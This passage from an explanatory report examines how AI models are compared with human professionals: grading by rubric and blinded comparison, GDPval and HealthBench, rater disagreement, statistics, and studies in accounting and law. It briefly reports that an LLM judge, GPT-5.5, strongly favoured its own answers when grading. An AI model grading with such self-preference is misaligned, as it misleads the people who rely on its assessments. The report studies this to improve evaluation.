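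METR's method also leaves out the times of people who failed, which works in the opposite direction because some of them might have needed many more hours to finish. On hard tasks, the recorded time may therefore be shorter than a typical professional would need. For some tasks, METR had no successful attempt to time and estimated how long the work would take, which is less reliable than measuring it.

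Whether the human baseline should be a contractor or a maintainer depends on who would otherwise do the work. A company that would hire a freelancer should compare the AI with freelancers. A company that would give the job to an employee of six years should compare the AI with that employee, and should let the AI read the project's old files and messages if it would have them in practice.

GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations, gives the human professionals some advantage over the AI. They drew the tasks from their own work, so they may have known things about the client or the purpose that the written request left out. The AI had only the request and its attached files. Giving the same request to a second professional would show how much that knowledge helped.

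## How should the work of experts and AI be graded?

Suppose a café owner sends her accounts to an accountant and to an AI model, and asks both whether she can afford a second cook. Each replies with a spreadsheet and a short memo. Researchers have three main ways to grade the replies, and the choice of method can change which reply is judged better.

The cheapest way to grade is to match each reply against a reference answer. The organisers work out beforehand that the café would have £6,000 a year left after paying the cook, and a reply passes if it gives that figure. A language model often checks the replies, because "£6,000" and "six thousand pounds" should both count. Matching suits questions with one right answer, such as the tax due on a sale, but it ignores the rest of the memo, so an accountant who adds that the café's lease runs out in March gets no credit for it.

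To use a rubric, experts list what a good memo should contain, such as the cook's full employment costs, the lease and a clear recommendation, and give each item a weight. A grader marks each item as met or not, adds up the points and divides by the maximum. This gives partial credit and shows where a memo lost marks. But a memo earns no points for ideas the experts didn't list in advance, as might happen if the accountant suggests closing on quiet Mondays to pay for the cook.

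In a blinded comparison, other accountants read the request and both memos without the authors' names, then pick the better one or call a tie. They can reward the Monday idea even though nobody expected it. This method takes the most professional time, and it shows only which memo is better, so both could be poor.

All three methods are in use. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a set of 1,000 questions with reference answers, a test on long documents in which an answer must meet every item in a rubric, and an office-work test that combines rubrics with pairwise comparisons.

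### How GDPval works

GDPval is the most extensive of the blinded comparisons with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From these they chose 44 occupations, including nursing, journalism and property brokerage, by taking the ones in each sector that have the highest total wages and are done mostly on computers.

Professionals with at least four years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks after passing an interview, a background check and a quiz. At least three people reviewed each task, and one of them checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the files provided.

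The published comparisons cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, its files, and the unlabelled work of the person and the AI. The grader then ranks the work and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

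The graders' written explanations show what they cared about. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best win-or-tie rate at 47.6%, did especially well on layout. GPT-5 was better at calculations and at following instructions, but often lost because of its formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The team then prompted it to check its files as images before submitting them, and gave it other advice on presentation. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. It is fair to count the squares, since a client would object to them too, but GPT-5's win rate rose without it becoming any better at accounting or law.

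The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content alone. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised the AI's work might have scored it lower because they disliked AI, or higher because they respected the technology. Asking graders to guess whether a human or an AI produced each piece would show how often they could tell, and whether their verdicts differed when they guessed correctly.

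GDPval scores have risen quickly since then. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking Beats Experts in 70.9% of Professional Tasks* gives expert-judged win-or-tie rates of 38.8% for GPT-5 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in April 2026, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. These later scores may not be directly comparable with the 2025 results, because it is unconfirmed whether professionals graded them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omits GDPval from its results tables.

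Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same 220 tasks but reports Elo ratings, which rank models by the results of head-to-head comparisons with other models. A model can top that ranking without being better than a professional, so its rating is not a win-or-tie rate against people.

### What does parity look like?

If graders call any ties, a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% is more than 2.4 points below parity with the professionals, because ties raise the rate at parity above 50%. For example, if two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins 45% and has a win-or-tie rate of 55%. In general, if they tie in a share *t* of comparisons, the rate at parity is (1 + *t*)/2.

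Ties can be very common. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. On accuracy, they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 4.8 in 28.5% of comparisons, preferred Claude in 26.4%, and judged the other 45.1% to be ties. Gemini's win-or-tie rate was 73.6% and Claude's was 71.5%, so either company could have advertised that its model matched or beat the other more than 70% of the time.

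For GDPval, the win-or-tie rates alone are enough for a rough check of whether a model matched the professionals. A model that wins as often as it loses has a win-or-tie rate of at least 50%, so Claude Opus 4.1, whose rate was lower than that in 2025, was below parity. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons. If it had won the same share, about 70% would have been ties. That seems unlikely for work as varied as slide decks and spreadsheets, so GPT-5.5 probably won more often than it lost.

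Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would make such guesses unnecessary. Feng and colleagues subtract losses from wins, which gives two equal systems a score of zero no matter how often they tie.

A rate of 100% is not a sensible target either, because a second professional as good as the first would lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, and even a much better one would sometimes lose because of a grader's taste. The rate also doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. A model could win nine comparisons with neater slides and lose the tenth by inventing a sales figure. For this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues also had graders rate how serious GPT-5's failures were.

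### Can a rubric favour long answers?

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers to health questions. According to TechRound, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries and collected 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, worth up to 10 points each, with penalties for misleading advice. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and that the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

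OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored them. A good physician could lose under this kind of scoring. Suppose a mother writes that her daughter has a temperature of 39°C and asks whether to take her to hospital. The physician replies, "How old is she? If she's under three months, or hard to wake, take her in now." The AI writes a page of sound general advice but doesn't ask the child's age.

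| Criterion | Points available | Physician | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the child is | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives signs that need urgent care | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Explains how to use paracetamol safely | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Recommends fluids | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains what a fever is | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests when to check again | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **38** | **21 (55%)** | **28 (74%)** |

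The AI scores 19 percentage points higher even though it left out the most important question. The physician also knows about fluids and paracetamol, but decided that the mother first needed to know whether to leave for the hospital, and was marked down for four omissions as a result.

Doctors who answer briefly in HealthBench would lose points in the same way. The models' higher scores are good evidence that their answers covered more of the listed points, but weaker evidence of better medical judgement. The Decoder reports that, in early tests, doctors could improve on answers from September 2024 models. This suggests that the doctors knew some of the points their own answers left out.

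A newer version, HealthBench Professional, gives physicians better conditions. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Wizwand, they answered in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer would lose about 5.9 points. After this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 63.4%.

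The deduction discourages padding but would do little for the physician in the example, because the AI's page of advice could fit within 2,000 characters, or about 300 words, and so lose no points. Making the most important criteria compulsory would help the physician more. PRBench's rule fails any answer that misses a criterion worth 8 points or more, so under it the physician would pass and the AI would fail.

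Blinded comparisons can favour long answers too. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every AI system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5, whose answers were shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, came last on all five qualities the physicians judged. Some of the longer answers may have been more accurate, since a system that finds more evidence has more to write. But physicians may also take detail as a sign of accuracy.

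Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence, an AI tool made for doctors, beat the general-purpose models. They also discuss a study that found the opposite, in which 12 physicians at one institution scored each answer separately against a rubric. The two studies also used different questions and graders, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results came from the grading method.

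### When experts disagree

GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one grader picked a winner and the other called a tie. Graders who picked winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. When other graders reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they rated it better than the professional's 23% of the time.

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues had physicians rate answers on a five-point scale and counted any two ratings within one point of each other as agreement. By that measure agreement was 74% to 77%, a higher figure than GDPval's. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

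Adding graders helps when their disagreements are random. One accountant may overlook a wrong total while another is distracted by an ugly chart, and averaging their grades tends to cancel out such mistakes. Averaging helps much less when graders want different things from the work.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in psychiatry. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and collected 360 replies from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together with the scoring guide. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm, without knowing which model wrote it.

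The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By a common convention, anything under 0.40 is poor. The replies may have been similar in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the psychiatrists had similar standards. But that can't explain why one psychiatrist was consistently stricter than another.

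The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional. He or she gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

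One psychiatrist considered the replies good and the other considered them inadequate, and each could defend their reasons. The average of their two marks is 3, a middling score that reflects neither judgment. A developer who trained a model to raise the average could end up with replies that meet neither psychiatrist's standard.

Experts disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings were about 0.6 points from the average. They disagreed least about replies on ADHD, where the figure was 0.46 points. The difference is small on a five-point scale, but it is worrying because bad replies about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts could do the most damage.

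Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that more than 100 psychiatrists whom the researchers later polled at a conference split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll was informal, but it makes it less likely that the original three were unusual. Adding raters would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle which standard to use.

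Reporting the results under each standard would be more useful. Organisers can also take the disputed question out of the ratings. A health service could decide whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI, and graders would then only have to check whether it did. Removing the question from the ratings would also make it easier to add an expert baseline. A human psychiatrist can't truthfully say "I'm an AI", so the strict standard would be unfair to human experts, and a reply with those words would reveal its author to the graders.

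Many studies have too few graders to reveal such a split. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI answers about health, and 22 of them used only one or two graders. A study with one grader can't detect any disagreement, and if two graders disagree, their scores don't show which of them is closer to the rest of the profession.

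### Can an LLM judge replace the experts?

Expert grading is slow. At an hour each, the 1,980 GDPval comparisons for one model would take a professional about a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, while the human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because the tasks needed internet access or software it didn't have.

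Even a gap of five points matters if the extra errors favour one side. The automated grader agreed less with people when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that language models often prefer their own answers. Running more comparisons with the same grader would not remove that preference.

Feng and colleagues tested LLM judges more directly. Physicians made 1,156 comparisons between pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. Neither the physicians nor the LLMs saw the systems' names. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently.

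The team measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Combining the three judges' rankings did not help, giving a tau of −0.067. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours in a single ranking changes its tau by 0.33.

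The physicians' ranking has weaknesses too. OpenEvidence ran the survey, the questions came from its own users, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. These problems could have helped OpenEvidence, but they don't explain why GPT-5.5 rated itself so much higher than the physicians did.

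An LLM judge can still be useful for quick checks between rounds of expert grading. It should come from a different developer than the models it judges, and experts should grade a sample of the same work, including work by people, to find the judge's errors. Feng and colleagues compared only AI systems, so their results don't show whether an LLM judge would grade a physician's work fairly. If it gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, it could underrate human experts even when it ranks the AI systems correctly.

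## How much data does a comparison need?

Even a perfectly graded comparison depends partly on chance. An AI that beats the experts by 5 points on one set of tasks might beat them by 1 or 12 points on another set of the same kind. The gap would also change if different experts did the work.

### Tasks and people

An accounting test with 20 tasks might happen to include four on a tax rule that the AI handles badly. A larger test reduces the effect of this kind of luck. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The second figure is less certain, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider range. An employer usually cares about the second figure, because the AI will work on accounts that weren't in the test.

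Adding tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few experts. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* compared an AI model with three radiologists at spotting a type of bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The AI correctly cleared 81.7% of the children without the condition, and the radiologists averaged 77.1%, a statistically significant difference. But two of the radiologists scored 87.2% and 89%, and the AI led only because the third scored 55%. If we treat the three as a sample of all radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 30% to 100%. Testing the same three on ten thousand more X-rays would give very precise scores for each of them but leave that interval almost as wide.

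Smaller differences between experts can still change the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined peer reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found that 93.6% of the top-rated human reviewers' points were correct, compared with 86.0% of the lowest-rated reviewers' points. Sorting reviewers by rating probably exaggerates the gap, but an AI that scored 90% could look better or worse than humans depending on which reviewers took part.

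A large number of data points can come from only a few people and cases. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study in which 11 radiologists read many of the same 50 cases and produced more than 16,000 findings. The study's statistical test treated every finding as independent. But findings from the same radiologist are related, because some radiologists are quicker to report abnormalities than others, and so are findings from the same case, because some cases are harder for everyone. The study therefore probably overstated its statistical significance.

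Questions that share material cause the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the margin of error for a reading test with many questions on each passage. The correct margin was three times as wide as the margin calculated by treating the questions as unrelated. Ten questions about one client's accounts likewise provide less information than one question about each of ten clients.

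### Several readers for the same cases

Radiologists have a standard design for such comparisons, the multi-reader multi-case study. Several people read the same scans, and the analysis separates variation between scans from variation between readers. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that the results can apply to patients and doctors in general only if the samples of both are representative and the analysis allows for variation in both.

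The US Food and Drug Administration recommends the design to companies whose software marks suspicious areas on scans. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the agency asks them to justify the number of readers as well as the number of cases. These studies usually compare doctors with and without the software, but the same reasoning applies when the AI works alone.

Having every reader assess every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. This is practical for scans that take minutes to read, but less so for accounts that can take a week to prepare. Suppose the organisers can pay for 200 pieces of work. Four accountants could each prepare the same 50 sets of accounts, or 20 accountants could each prepare ten of the 50, with four people still preparing each set. The second plan costs about the same and represents the profession much better.

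*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more. The study used 17 radiologists and 500 cases. Four is a very low minimum when readers can differ as much as the three who read the children's X-rays.

### Comparing results task by task

When the AI and the experts do the same tasks, researchers can compare them on each one, which they call a paired analysis. In an invented test of 200 tasks, with one expert answer for each task, the results are:

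| | Experts right | Experts wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **140** | **60** | **200** |

The AI gets 75% of 200 tasks right and the experts get 70%. On 130 tasks, both are right or both are wrong, so the AI's lead comes entirely from the other 70, where only the AI is right on 40 and only the experts are right on 30. If the AI and the experts were equally good, each of those 70 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time.

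This calculation is a version of the McNemar test, which is commonly used for paired right-or-wrong results. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake prefer a less cautious version in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), which gives about 24% here. By either calculation, luck could easily explain the lead.

A confidence interval is more useful because it also shows how large the real difference might be. Each task scores +1 if only the AI was right, −1 if only the experts were right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the variance is about 0.35. Dividing the variance by the number of tasks and taking the square root, which is Miller's formula, gives a standard error of √(0.35/200), or about 0.042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −3 to +13 points.

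Pairing helps most when the AI and the experts find the same tasks hard. Suppose only the AI was right on 15 tasks and only the experts were right on five. The total scores would still be 75% and 70%, so readers couldn't use them to tell this case from the previous one. But the interval would run from about +1 to +9, and the AI would be clearly ahead.

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) compared an AI with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on scans from 391 patients. It measured the chance that a patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.92 (interval 0.89 to 0.94) and the radiologists scored 0.88 (interval 0.85 to 0.91). The AI was significantly better in the study's paired comparison, even though the two intervals overlap.

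### Superior, equivalent or non-inferior?

An AI is superior to the experts if the whole confidence interval for its lead is above zero. It is equivalent if the whole interval is within a margin of zero too small to matter. It is non-inferior if it is not worse than the experts by more than that margin, which requires only that the lower end of the interval be above minus the margin.

Two people normally read each mammogram in the UK's screening programme. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI, with people still settling disagreements. They set a margin of 5 points in advance. The share of cancers found was 1.2 percentage points higher with the AI than with two human readers, with an interval of −0.7 to +3.2.

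| Claim | Interval needed with a 5-point margin | Invented test (−3 to +13) | Warren and colleagues (−0.7 to +3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Above 0 | No | No |
| Equivalent | Between −5 and +5 | No | Yes |
| Non-inferior | Above −5 | Yes | Yes |

If the organisers of the invented test set the margin in advance, they have shown that the AI is non-inferior, but not that it is superior. They haven't shown that it is equivalent either, because it might be as much as 13 points better.

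The breast-screening interval is narrower partly because the two arrangements, which shared a first reader, usually agreed. The interval's width implies that they differed on only about 7% of the cancers, compared with 35% of the tasks in the invented test. The study was also larger, although only 723 of its 45,602 women, those with cancers found at screening or later, count towards the share of cancers found. Rare errors require even larger studies, because a small study may record none by chance.

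#### Why "no significant difference" isn't equality

Suppose a developer tests an AI on only 20 tasks. The AI gets 12 right and the experts get 15, including three that only the AI gets right and six that only the experts do. The difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the AI's score minus the experts' runs from about −44 to +14 points, so the AI could be far worse. Small studies can easily produce such results. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

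In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated consultations. The AI scored significantly higher on 20 of 21 rubric items. On the other item, avoiding made-up information, the difference was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of −0.05 to +0.10. They warn readers not to interpret this as equivalence.

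#### Non-inferior to whom?

The interval of −3 to +13 accounts for chance in the choice of tasks but not in the choice of experts. Suppose four experts each did 50 of the 200 tasks, and the AI's lead over them was −6, 0, +10 and +16 points. The average lead is still 5 points, but an interval based on how much the lead varies among the four experts is about −11 to +21. The AI might be 11 points worse than the profession, so the test no longer shows that it is non-inferior with a 5-point margin.

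Li and colleagues' main interval has a similar weakness. The AI led by 1.35 points on a five-point scale, with an interval of +1.15 to +1.54. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 58 cases as independent even though each audiologist handled three or four on average. But the AI scored higher in all 58 cases, so a better calculation probably wouldn't change the overall result.

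### Who should set the margin?

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest difference that matters. For professional work, that depends on how much harm an extra error does and what the AI offers in return, such as a lower price or a shorter wait. Clients, patients and the professionals or regulators responsible for them should make that judgement, rather than the AI's developer, who has an interest in a wide margin.

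They also need to set the margin before anyone sees the results. With a margin of 3 points, the AI in the invented test would fail, because the exact lower limit is −3.2. A developer who already knew that could choose 5 points and justify it afterwards.

The same margin can also allow very different amounts of harm. Like earlier studies, Warren and colleagues used a 5-point margin for both the share of cancers found and the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared. In their sample, 5 points is about 36 missed cancers or 2,200 unnecessary recalls. They suggest considering separate margins in future. Separate margins wouldn't have changed their conclusion about recalls, since the two arrangements cleared nearly the same share of women, but they might matter for a less accurate AI.

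### Borrowed expert scores

Researchers who can't afford to test experts sometimes take a score from an earlier study, but they then lose the paired comparison. Suppose the experts' 70% in the invented test came from 50 different tasks in an earlier study. The AI would still lead by 5 points, but the interval would widen to about −9 to +19, and the result would no longer show that the AI is non-inferior. If the earlier study didn't report how many tasks and people it used, nobody could calculate the interval.

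A difference in difficulty is worse, because no amount of data removes it. If the borrowed tasks were hard enough to lower the experts' score by 10 points, the experts would have scored 80% on the AI's tasks, and the AI would be 5 points behind. Giving experts and the AI different versions of a test has the same effect. On the virology questions, for example, experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to find only one.

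Published baselines often leave out the details needed to check for such differences. Of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline in the *HumanVQA* audit of image-based tests, only one stated a time limit. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to explain any human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, such as the best expert's score compared with a model's mean.

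If researchers have to borrow an expert score from an earlier study, they can run the AI on that study's exact tasks, with the same format and grading. If they also get the experts' results for each task from the earlier team, they can still do a paired analysis.

### Repeated runs and lucky winners

An AI model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. Miller gives an example with two models and 198 questions. With one run each, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 13.2 points. With ten runs each, it has the same chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 points.

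Repeating tasks helps less in a comparison with experts, who can't easily repeat a task because they remember it. The FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks before showing a reader the same scans again. If only the AI repeats the 198 questions, Miller's formula gives a detectable gap of about 10.8 points.

Repeated runs also can't replace additional tasks, because ten runs on 20 tasks produce 200 answers but still cover only 20 tasks. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point gap would take about 969 questions even if the models answered each question the same way every time. In the invented test, the organisers would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming a true 5-point lead. Few tests of long professional projects are that large, so most can detect only big differences.

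Picking the best-scoring AI model after seeing the results tends to overstate its ability. Suppose 20 models each have a 70% chance of getting any task right, independently of one another. On 200 tasks, the best would score about 76% on average, by luck. If experts also scored 70%, a developer could announce a 6-point lead that doesn't exist. Trying 20 prompts with one model and reporting the best result has the same effect. The developer should choose the model and prompt on one set of tasks and compare them with experts on another.

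Choosing tasks after seeing the results can bias the comparison too. The FDA advises against adding cases to a study based on how the software performed on them. A company could otherwise add the cases its AI gets right. XpertBench instead kept tasks on which leading models did poorly, which would put those models at a disadvantage against experts.

### Test items seen in training

A model may have seen a test's questions and answers during training, while the experts see them for the first time. If so, the model's score partly measures memorization, and adding more questions from the same source doesn't correct this.

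In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and found 13.8% of them online with their correct answers. When they had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, the average score of six older models fell by 5.1 points. It fell by 7.0 points on versions that described key people or events indirectly, and by 19.8 points on the law questions among those versions.

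The falls are consistent with memorisation, but the evidence is weak. There were only about 17 law questions, and GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals. The indirect versions may also be harder for anyone. Giving lawyers both versions would help show how much of the fall came from the wording.

Keeping the test secret is better protection. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't access. When older data is the only option, researchers can remove anything the model was trained on. Warren and colleagues found that some women's scans had been used to train the AI, and replaced them with scans from similar women.

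New cases can still resemble the training data too closely. Petrick and colleagues recommend drawing test patients from different hospitals than the training patients, or at least from a different period, because scans from one hospital tend to be alike. An accounting test could use clients the developer has never worked with and accounts from after the model's training.

A model can also learn the scoring rubric without seeing the test cases. Li and colleagues' AI practised on 73 training cases, and an automated grader scored its performance with the same 21-item rubric that the human graders later used. The 58 test cases were new, but the AI's instructions reflected what the graders would reward. Its largest lead was on an item that included giving the patient a written plan. A good audiologist who didn't know that this earned points might skip it in a simulated consultation. Unless the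 audiologists had the same practice with the rubric, the comparison probably overstates how much better the AI was at audiology.

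## What have comparisons found in accounting, law, business and medicine?

In a 2026 accounting study, an AI model got full marks on tasks where licensed accountants averaged about 37%. In a 2026 test of business decisions, experts solved 92% of the problems and the best AI model solved 57%. Both gaps depend heavily on how the organisers designed the tasks and who they asked to do them.

### Accounting

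Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build AI tests and sells evaluation data, gave 12 certified public accountants four month-end closes, the routine work of settling a company's books for the month. The accountants averaged about five and a half years' experience, according to *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026). For each close, they searched the company's working files for the right figures, did the calculations and delivered a table of results.

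Working without AI, the accountants averaged about 37%. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

A perfect record on 20 attempts is good evidence of reliability on these four closes, because a model that got full marks 86% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting them 20 times in a row. But four closes are a tiny sample of accounting work.

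The accountants' 37% was above the 30% average that the task writers expected from junior accountants and below the 55% they expected from mid-level ones. Barton calls the participants junior, so the score is not a sign that Mercor picked weak accountants. However, some firms might call a person with five and a half years' experience mid-level, and by that standard the participants did worse than expected.

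The expectations were low because Mercor had originally written the tasks to make AI models fail, and simplified them for this study. The tasks had accumulated realistic but easily missed requirements that build on one another. If an accountant overlooks one unpaid invoice, the expenses will be too low, the profit too high and the tax estimate wrong, so one mistake loses the marks for three figures. A manager reviewing the table would find that mistake and correct it in minutes. The accountants' average therefore doesn't mean that they get most of their ordinary work wrong.

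Tasks written to defeat AI should put it at a disadvantage, which makes the perfect score more impressive. But models have improved a great deal since these were written. Eighteen months before the study, the best models scored below the accountants' average on the same tasks. The remaining difficulty is mostly in searching many files and following detailed instructions exactly, which current models do very well.

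The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Claude had neither, but accountants normally rely on both, so their absence probably lowered the accountants' scores more than Claude's.

Barton puts the cost of each criterion met at $0.21 for Claude and $10.35 for an accountant on the median US wage, a ratio of 49. The ratio is partly due to the accountants' low scores. If they had scored 74% in the same time, each criterion would have cost half as much and the ratio would have been about 25. A firm would also have to pay somebody to check Claude's tables, which could easily cost more than producing them.

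Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results, because it builds benchmarks and Barton argues that new ones should measure work that was previously impossible or too expensive. But he is open about the study's weaknesses, and even the best accountant scored lower than Claude. The small sample and harsh scoring are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Claude was clearly more accurate than these accountants on well-defined closes with all the files supplied. The study doesn't show that Claude could do their jobs, because nobody had to call a client about a missing receipt or work out what to ask.

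### Law

The results in law are more mixed. For the *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, eight law firms supplied questions and documents typical of their work, along with ideal answers. Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, asked a legal-services company to find "average" independent lawyers. The lawyers had two weeks and the same instructions as the AI tools. They didn't know they were taking part in a study, which is a strength because people who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual.

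| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% |
| Extracting passages from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Marking up changes to contracts | 79.7% | 65.0% |
| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

The AI tools led by the most when the answer was in a document they already had. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and at researching company filings, which involves many steps. The 4-point difference on extracting passages could easily be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of 3.2 points.

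The AI companies chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication. Harvey withdrew from the company-filings task, which left only one tool. Withdrawals by weak tools would raise the average AI score but not the best score, which is the one in the right-hand column. Picking the best of several tools after seeing the results does inflate that score a little. Vals AI discloses that at least one participating company is its customer.

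An LLM judge checked each answer for the points in the law firms' ideal answers, and on most tasks the score was the share of those points the judge found. This may partly explain the lawyers' score of 50.3% on summaries, since a lawyer summarising a contract for a busy partner leaves things out on purpose.

A later study of legal research, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), compared four AI products with lawyers from a US firm, who answered 200 questions using any source except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The firm's lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Half of the overall score was for accuracy, on which the firm's lawyers averaged 71% and the AI products 80%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

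The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question and received fewer scores of zero. Vals AI believes their answers were often correct but brief, and so lost marks for leaving out details in the reference answer. A client who acts on the advice might well prefer a brief, correct answer to a longer one that is sometimes completely wrong. But some of the AI products' failures were technical errors that produced no answer, which a lawyer using the product would notice immediately.

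Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions. The AI products led by an average of 31 points on the questions they won, and the lawyers led by an average of 9 on the questions they won. If these figures described the same averages as the overall scores, the AI products would lead by about 21 points overall. The overall scores, which show a lead of 5 to 9 points, are the safer guide.

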